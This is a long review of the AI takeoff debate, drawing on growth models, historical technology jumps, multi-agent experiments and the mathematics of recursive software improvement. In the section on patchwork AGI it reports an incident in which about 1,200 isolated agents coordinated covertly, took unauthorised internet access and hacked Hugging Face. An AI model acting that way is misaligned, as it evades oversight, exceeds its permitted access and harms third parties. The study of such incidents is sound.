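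Hanson returned to the question on Overcoming Bias in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*. He defined a local explosion as a single project, using a tiny fraction of the world's resources, going within weeks from a system that one person can usually beat to one that can take over the world. He could accept much faster economic growth, but found it implausible that the growth would be so uneven.

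Hanson based this on his view that intelligence is an average of many abilities, each of which uses many specialised parts, or modules. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates far better needs far better versions of most of them. A project on the scale of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets couldn't produce that much innovation alone. The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software, and any feedback loop that helps the project helps outsiders too. The project can sell its improvements, which lets other people build on them, or keep them secret and give up revenue it could have used to grow. Hanson compared the scenario to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it alone and waving it about in the town square.

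He made one exception, for brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. Emulations that almost work aren't very useful, so he could see how the first working ones might bring a sudden gain.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a paragraph in which Hanson gives fifteen arguments against a local intelligence explosion. He argues, for example, that high-level design has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that better hardware seems to drive progress in algorithms, and that a few geniuses don't account for most research progress. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are much less definite than he is, and Muehlhauser agreed.

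Each man was right about a different part of what has happened since. Developers now get a wide range of skills from one general training process, which doesn't look much like assembling thousands of separate modules. Hanson's 2014 suggestion that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" also now looks far too slow. But several companies have systems close to the frontier, and information about how to build them has leaked much as Hanson would have predicted.

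The disagreement, in the terms of Yudkowsky's 2013 report, is about whether the multiplication factor can exceed 1 for a single project or only for the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky asked why growth driven by human knowledge hasn't been local, since increasing returns ought to favour whoever is already ahead. Part of the answer must be that knowledge spreads when employees change jobs, customers take products apart and rivals read the same journals. An AI developer can keep a trained model on its own servers, but it will find it harder to keep the ideas behind the model secret, at least while people are still doing the research.

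### Vinding and Sotala on what improves itself

Hanson argued that no single project could outgrow the world. Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* makes the more radical claim that people's power never came from individual intelligence. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes the book at length and examines it. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, it depends on many kinds of tools, including the brain's specialised processes, a voice, physical devices, inherited ideas and other people's labour. No one could make a laptop, or even a pencil, alone. Vinding says that thirty humans without the knowledge of earlier generations would have about as much power over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Unlike chimpanzees, people can accumulate information, mostly through language, and it takes millions of them to make much of it.

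On this view, human-level AI is a much less important milestone than it sounds, because one more human-level mind adds very little. An AI system would have to match what human society can do, and the easiest way to do that would be to work with society. Vinding adds that much of the knowledge that runs the economy isn't written down. People learn how to operate an oil rig or read a face through practice, and a newcomer couldn't deduce these skills from first principles.

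This weakens one of Yudkowsky's favourite pieces of evidence, since the enormous gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved may owe more to culture than to a much better individual brain. But a sudden change is still possible. Some fairly small difference in the brain made it possible to accumulate culture, and Hanson himself says that sharing culture plausibly has a threshold. An AI system would also start with access to most of what people have written, so it wouldn't have to repeat that slow accumulation.

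Sotala found the argument from unwritten knowledge less convincing than it would have been a few years earlier. Such knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which machines were getting good at. An AI system by DeepMind had just improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15%, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. The usual obstacle was a shortage of data, which companies could fix by installing more sensors. Sotala expected businesses to reorganise around the information AI needs, as Amazon had done with warehouses whose layout makes little sense to the people working in them. He expected this to make the old know-how obsolete, so that no one would need to copy it.

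He also describes a scenario from the computer scientist J Storrs Hall. A single self-improving AI does best to work on whatever it is good at and buy everything else, because the rest of the economy is improving too, so no AI takes off alone. But AI systems that think a thousand times faster than people would prefer to deal with one another. If a person did a job that another such system finishes in what feels like an hour, the wait would feel like six weeks. Over time the machines trade mostly among themselves, and their community takes off. Hall suggests that it might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade.

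### Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas on a social explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the most confident recent statement of the collective view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a larger social unit of thought and left individual brains much as they were. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the system as a whole did for the economy.

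Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. They compare the outcome to the growth of a city, and conclude that building institutions for agents, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, deserves as much effort as building the agents.

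The historical pattern is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about speed. Language and writing took a very long time to have their full effects, and people could only learn and talk at human speed. The fact that earlier improvements were social also doesn't mean that future ones have to be. As Yudkowsky pointed out, people couldn't redesign their brains, so better organisation was one of the few ways they had to improve.

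Evans and colleagues also rely on an experimental finding about individual models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two of these models and to conventional models, and had another AI model label the contents of the working. After adjusting for length, they found that the share of solutions in which the model posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for the closest conventional model. DeepSeek-R1 also changed perspective more often. In its working on one chemistry problem, the labelling model identified five distinct points of view, including that of a sceptical checker.

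To find out whether this helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and located an internal feature that is active for expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In separate experiments, models rewarded only for correct and properly formatted answers also developed conversational habits.

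The effect on accuracy is large, but it is weak evidence for a plural explosion. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its work and backtrack far more often, and Kim, Lai and colleagues attribute part of the gain to that. Stopping to say "wait" may help by prompting a check, whether or not anything like a conversation is going on. More importantly, all the voices come from one model with one memory. If a single system can get some of the benefits of a group internally, that could equally make a local takeoff easier.

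### When teams of agents beat one agent

Experiments with separate agents are a more direct test. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step simply joined their outputs together. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated, and "hybrid" teams combined coordination with debate. The study tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks, all with the same tools and roughly equal computing budgets.

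| Tasks | Change in success rate from using a team (worst to best kind of team) |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The percentages are relative to a single agent. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, because one agent could read regulatory filings while others investigated other parts of the question. On Minecraft planning, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent teams only 17%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

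Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a rough average with many exceptions. Decentralised teams gained slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and the statistical model behind the estimate explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks each. The ability needed to reach 45% depends on how hard the tasks are. As models improve, they pass that level on today's tasks, but people then give them harder ones, on which a team may help again.

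The experiment's main limitation as evidence about takeoff is that it used equal computing budgets. It tests whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents is worthwhile, whereas a company with more chips could run more agents without taking computing away from the first. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) observes that the outcome of such comparisons depends on what is held constant, and that companies report large gains from teams of agents that use many times as much text. It also notes that the agents in the earlier tests all worked without a user. The results of Kim, Gu and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the losses from coordination than about the value of a larger workforce.

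However, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as developers apply more agents and compute to a problem, they will see more loss and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. A single agent may also be able to replace some teams of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance at much lower cost, until the library contains too many easily confused skills.

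### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence could plausibly appear in a group of agents before any single member has it. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group produces a financial report that no member could have produced alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator puts the report together. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour such arrangements, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

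Kim, Gu and colleagues found their largest gains in financial analysis, which supports the patchwork idea for work that divides easily. But their agents all had the same tools, so the gains came from covering more material in parallel. The researchers didn't test whether agents with different skills can together do what none of them can do alone. The losses on Minecraft planning also suggest that a patchwork would do badly on long chains of dependent steps, and so wouldn't yet be general.

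A patchwork of agents could become general without anyone noticing, because developers test individual models. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one group that has already formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to work on in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without a designed coordinator, but not how much more they achieved together than they could have separately.

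### Millions of copies of a top researcher

Suppose that AI systems become as good at AI research as the best people, and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Chan and colleagues estimate how many of them one developer could run. Models produce and read text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

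10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

This is equivalent to 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a much lower illustrative figure of 100,000.

The figure measures work done per day, not the number of minds. Machines can work around the clock, so about 6.7 million copies would do 20 million eight-hour days of work each day. If the hardware could run each copy ten times faster, 670,000 copies would do the same amount, so a developer could trade some collective superintelligence for speed. This would help with problems that are hard to divide.

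Such a workforce would greatly speed up tasks that many researchers can do separately and whose results are easy to check. It could review all of a company's code, try thousands of approaches to a proof or run huge numbers of small experiments. It would help much less with work that involves waiting. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the copies would also have to share the compute for experiments. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with the same compute, each would get one ten-thousandth as much as a researcher gets now.

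A research project might take 180 days, with 90 days of design and analysis by people and 90 days of training on computers. If millions of copies cut the first part to a single day, the project would still take 91 days, slightly more than half the original time. The gain would be much larger if the copies found a way to shorten the training run or do without it. Chan and colleagues mention the possibility of continuing to improve an existing model after its initial training, and a company with 20 million researchers would look for other ways. But the researchers couldn't divide up a problem in which each discovery depends on the last, and in biology they would still have to wait for cells to grow.

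### Can numbers make up for quality?

The estimate assumes that each copy is as good as a top researcher. Before AI reaches that level, a developer could run millions of weaker copies, and the standard economic model of research implies that enough of them would do as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so uses a model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute.

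The objection is strongest when the hard part is knowing what to try. A million students could propose a million experiments, and one might be brilliant, but somebody would still have to recognise it. A large number of workers is a better substitute for talent when proposals are easy to check, since a computer can test every proposed program and keep the one that works. Copies of one model are also at a disadvantage to students because they are likely to share the same blind spots.

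Better methods can also achieve what adding more researchers can't. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AlphaFold in some ways achieved what would have taken millions of researcher-years of experiments. AlphaFold is a narrow system, but it suggests how valuable a new kind of ability can be.

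Tadepalli's point doesn't necessarily imply a slower takeoff. Millions of weak copies will have less effect than the standard model predicts if they can't replace strong researchers, but once the copies are good enough, the hardware overhang could make the change abrupt. Chan and colleagues point out that if a crowd of mediocre researchers can't match a genius, improvements in ability may be worth more than the usual calculations assume.

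### Does a collective takeoff have to be slow?

Collective takeoff could be fast, though people often associate it with gradual change because societies and economies have changed gradually in the past. Most of the reasons for that slow pace are specific to people, who take decades to educate and can't be copied. In Hall's scenario, the AI community doubles about every seven months, so half of its 5 billion human equivalents arrive in the last seven months of the decade. He also thought that a new set of ideas could spread through a network of AI systems within minutes.

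A collective could also improve suddenly because someone finds a better way to organise it. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might become general gradually, as skills accumulate, or abruptly, when a smarter coordinating system starts to distribute the work. The second case resembles Bostrom's hardware overhang, except that the agents already exist and only the organisation is missing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question of whether AI collectives could improve recursively through division of labour. Specialisation would free up resources, which the collective could use to become more productive and specialise further. No one yet knows how far this could go, and the losses that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt it would be easy.

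A reader of Sotala's post objected that manufacturing and transport are slow enough to rule out a takeoff lasting minutes or days, and might even stretch it over several decades. This slowness seriously limits anything that needs new factories, but it limits a takeoff in software less. Both points apply whether the takeoff involves a single superintelligent system or many systems.

A takeoff that begins across the whole economy could still end with one project far ahead if progress becomes fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best private ones, which is a modest lead at the present rate of progress. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Followers might shorten the delay by using AI to copy the leader more quickly, but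 the leader might lengthen it by keeping its best systems secret.

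## Evidence from economic history, evolution and past technologies

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters look for earlier changes that resemble one. Economic growth has sped up enormously since prehistory, one lineage of apes came to dominate the planet, and a few technologies have suddenly improved far beyond their past trends. But some industries have had to hire more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

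### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of economic history as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson used economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output, but replaced the oldest ones with newer population estimates. Three "growth modes" fit the resulting 54 data points with an average error of 1.7%.

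| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected) |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new growth mode brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson was much less sure when this mode would arrive, and his estimates ranged from 1976 to 2120 depending on what he assumed the modes had in common.

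There might be little warning. In his illustration, the new mode makes growth only 6% faster than usual in 2041 (3.2% instead of 3%, say), and its effect the year before is too small to notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This would be a very fast takeoff by Christiano's economic measure, but it needn't be local, because a growth mode describes the whole economy.

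The forecast is based on two earlier speed-ups, or three if we count the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. It is also sensitive to the choice of model. When Hanson added four exponential curves together instead, the fit was almost as good, but the predicted next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years.

Recent growth also fits poorly with Hanson's industrial mode, in which output doubles every 6.3 years. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he attributed the slower growth to the world being in the middle of a slow transition to that mode. Growth should then have kept speeding up, but output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

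### Kremer's link between population and invention

Hanson's model describes the accelerations without explaining them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers an explanation with two parts. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so if each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size:

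population growth rate = constant × population

In Kremer's data, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and its population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 it had 3 billion people, and the growth rate was 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, roughly as the model predicts.

Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that, around 10,000 BC, largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more technology and grown denser populations. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The five regions ranked in the same order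 by technology as by land area, which Kremer calculates would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so size may not fully explain the result.

Taken literally, Kremer's equation implies that population becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and put that date at Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth has been slowing for decades. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Extra output then no longer led to extra inventors, which broke the loop.

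AI could close the feedback loop between economic output and research again, since a company can spend its profits on chips and run more AI researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* uses models of this loop to argue that AI might raise economic growth above 30% a year. It acknowledges that income per person in the leading economies has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

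Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. He found that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. The median date at which his curve reaches infinity is 2047. The model puts the chance that it never does at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest and might either accelerate or collapse, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

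### How much of the early record is real

Much of this history is reconstructed. De Long inferred world output in 5000 BC from population estimates, which are themselves very uncertain, using an assumed relationship between population growth and income. Hanson's two oldest figures are guesses from genetic evidence. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

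Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that early growth rates might be wrong by a factor of several but were certainly tiny, so the absolute errors hardly affect his regression. He also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. This is a good defence of the claim that growth is much faster now than in the Stone Age, but a poor defence of the claim that it accelerated steadily in between. Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that an error of only a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 could change whether growth appears to have sped up after that date.

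Garfinkel thinks the reliable evidence fits a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long-standing trend. If so, the record contains one well-documented acceleration, which is little evidence of whether there will be another. Christiano pointed out that growth since 1500 doesn't look like a switch between two constant rates either. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took: 600 years ending in 1570, then about 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, so the acceleration lasted for four centuries and then stopped.

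In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model only to pre-1700 data, the predicted probability of output as high as the 1820 level was about 10%. But he doubted that episodic growth would make the future any calmer. A far faster growth mode could follow Hanson's next one within days, so a series of episodes can also head towards infinite output at a finite date.

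The evidence since 1500 shows that economic growth isn't fixed at 3% a year, but it is too weak to support a forecast of a takeoff that lasts only weeks.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better mental algorithms. If a larger brain had been enough, he argues, evolution would have produced human-level intelligence much sooner, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

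Yudkowsky draws on the pace of human evolution. Our ancestors didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection works without foresight, yet it kept producing worthwhile improvements to the brain at a reasonable rate. Yudkowsky infers that a mind able to redesign itself would make such improvements faster and faster, because each one would also make it better at redesigning itself.

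He discusses two weaknesses in this inference. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so progress could have been steady despite diminishing returns. We would also see a history in which intelligence evolved, however hard that was, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's reply to this precedent the "changing selection pressures" argument. Since evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or culture, some simple changes might have made them much better at both, and evolution was not especially likely to find those changes early. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time. This contrast is weaker when developers train a system on one thing, such as predicting text, and hope it becomes good at another.

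A second reply, like Vinding's, is that the big gain came from culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that in most animal species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only slight genetic changes remain, whereas humans hand down part of their knowledge. Hanson's figures, though of uncertain value, fit this account. Human brains did not immediately make people powerful, since the hunting economy took 224,000 years to double.

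If culture explains the gain, AI developers may already have obtained the equivalent by training models on humanity's written knowledge. A similar jump would require some other ability that AI systems lack, perhaps a way for every copy of a system to learn at once from one copy's experience.

The argument for a sudden jump depends on human culture having started with a small change, but nobody knows exactly what that change was. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so a trait such as children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge could be a result of culture rather than its cause. We therefore can't tell how small the original change was.

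### Jumps in past technologies

Evolution provides only one example of a possible jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined a larger sample of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Katja Grace and her colleagues collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, then looked for measures with enough historical data.

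AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the departure from it was unmistakable.

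| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (1889) | tallest structure ever built | about 10,000 years |
| First nuclear weapons | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| A new superconductor (1987) | highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin (1793) | cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
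| Chess programs (1984–2018) | playing strength | none above 10 years |

Ten events produced large and robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends, nearly a third, contained at least one. The researchers treat that share as a loose upper bound because they had deliberately looked for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that about four of a separate list of 50 technologies would pass the same test, and suggested that even this might be too high.

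The rate per year is more useful for forecasting. An average trend in the AI Impacts sample had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in any decade. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump quite low and found the arguments that AI is a special case unconvincing, though not decisively so.

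Most of the large jumps were in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. Of the 16 trends in such features, 11 had a large jump, compared with none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. Nuclear weapons show the same contrast. They released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but don't clearly seem to have made explosives more cost-effective at first. This supports Christiano's expectation that whatever people are willing to pay for will change gradually, although six trends are very few.

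The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that was already accelerating. Someone who thinks AI progress is accelerating will therefore see fewer discontinuities than someone who expects steady exponential growth.

A trend can become steeper without jumping, so even a reliable base rate for jumps wouldn't be enough to predict how long takeoff lasts. The record for superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Annual gains in the land speed record increased from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. These changes of pace are closer than jumps to what most people mean by a fast takeoff, but AI Impacts didn't calculate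 how common they are.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The most direct historical evidence for a slow takeoff comes from research itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But Bloom and colleagues found that the industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up this pace as it did in the early 1970s. The output of each researcher, measured this way, has therefore halved roughly once a decade. They found a similar decline in other industries and products.

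This decline doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI could supply the extra researchers. Chip density doubled more than twenty times while the chip industry's research effort doubled about four times. If every doubling of density had doubled the supply of chip researchers, there would have been far more than the industry needed to keep up the pace, and progress would have accelerated. Whether the same would happen in AI depends on how quickly returns diminish in AI research, which researchers have tried to estimate separately.

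Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether researchers have become less productive. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for a given research effort. Growth in a firm's patents is still about as strongly associated with growth in its productivity as before, but the productivity growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

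The two findings have different implications for AI. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains, if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a huge supply of artificial researchers. If something outside research is holding growth back, those researchers could produce plenty of ideas while output barely speeds up. Such a bottleneck would slow AI's impact more than the growth of its capabilities.

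Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can start patenting smaller inventions. Bloom and colleagues' measure is also imperfect. They calculate research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers, so anything that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) add in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity seems to rise by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, in which case a falling percentage growth rate would be normal. These criticisms matter more for whole economies than for chips, where density directly measures technical progress and has kept growing exponentially.

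### Choosing a reference class

A forecast based on similar past cases depends on which cases the forecaster chooses, a group statisticians call the reference class. For example, Hanson's growth modes suggest that the world economy would take about two weeks to double once AI matches people at everything, while the recent past suggests about 20 years, roughly 500 times as long.

Yudkowsky thinks forecasting AI from past cases is unreliable because people choose different cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, and an online commentator chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are a good guide to this year's Christmas shopping, which will be much like last year's, but he thinks they are a poor guide to something that differs from all of them more than they differ from one another.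 He would rather compare the causes at work, though he concedes that complicated causal models are hard to test on so little data.

Roodman argues that forecasters can give weight to both steady growth and the accelerating curve. Someone who expects steady growth but gives even a small weight to the accelerating curve should take extreme outcomes much more seriously. This is reasonable, but instead of choosing a single reference class, forecasters must now choose the weights, and there is no formula for deriving them from history.

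Comparing causes narrows the choice of precedent. Kremer's loop is relevant if companies can turn AI's output into more AI researchers, as they already do when they spend revenue on chips. The evolutionary precedent is relevant if developers are overlooking an ability that would be easy to add. The record of chip research points to a slowdown if AI labour grows more slowly than the problems get harder. Whether it will depends on facts about AI research that economic history cannot supply.

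## The mathematics of AI systems improving AI systems

Kremer explained economic history as a loop in which people produced inventions and inventions supported more people. Economists now model AI research with a similar loop, in which AI systems take the place of people.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy example. Each AI system writes one research paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many systems. The first doubling takes two papers, so one system needs two months. If the second takes six papers, two systems need three months. If the third takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

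If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two systems can write them in a month and a half. If each further doubling also takes half again as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

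### The standard model

Most recent models of this loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.

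The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling, which corresponds to a β above 0.

Percentage growth stays steady if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort:

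r = λ/β

Now suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of compute, C, the number of AI researchers is proportional to how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises with A, and both the exponent 1+λ−β and r are greater than 1.

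*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the threshold without assuming constant exponents. Progress accelerates as long as a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%. If this holds only for a while, the result is a growth spurt.

Below, r always means λ/β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 at λ = β, but otherwise they generally differ. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

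### How long the doublings take

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If the first takes a year, the model gives:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
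| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty make it about a million times as efficient. In the first row, the total time converges near 7.7 years, so all the doublings after the twentieth would occur in the next six months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The usual view is that the model could fit well over a large range but fail as software approached some limit.

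The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doublings take about 15 years in total.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it takes a month instead of a year, the 7.7 years become 7.7 months. With a short first doubling, even a process that is slowing down can be fast for a while. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes one month, and there is no duplication. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. This matters because attempts to measure r have produced values both above and below 1.

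### Can research absorb a growing workforce?

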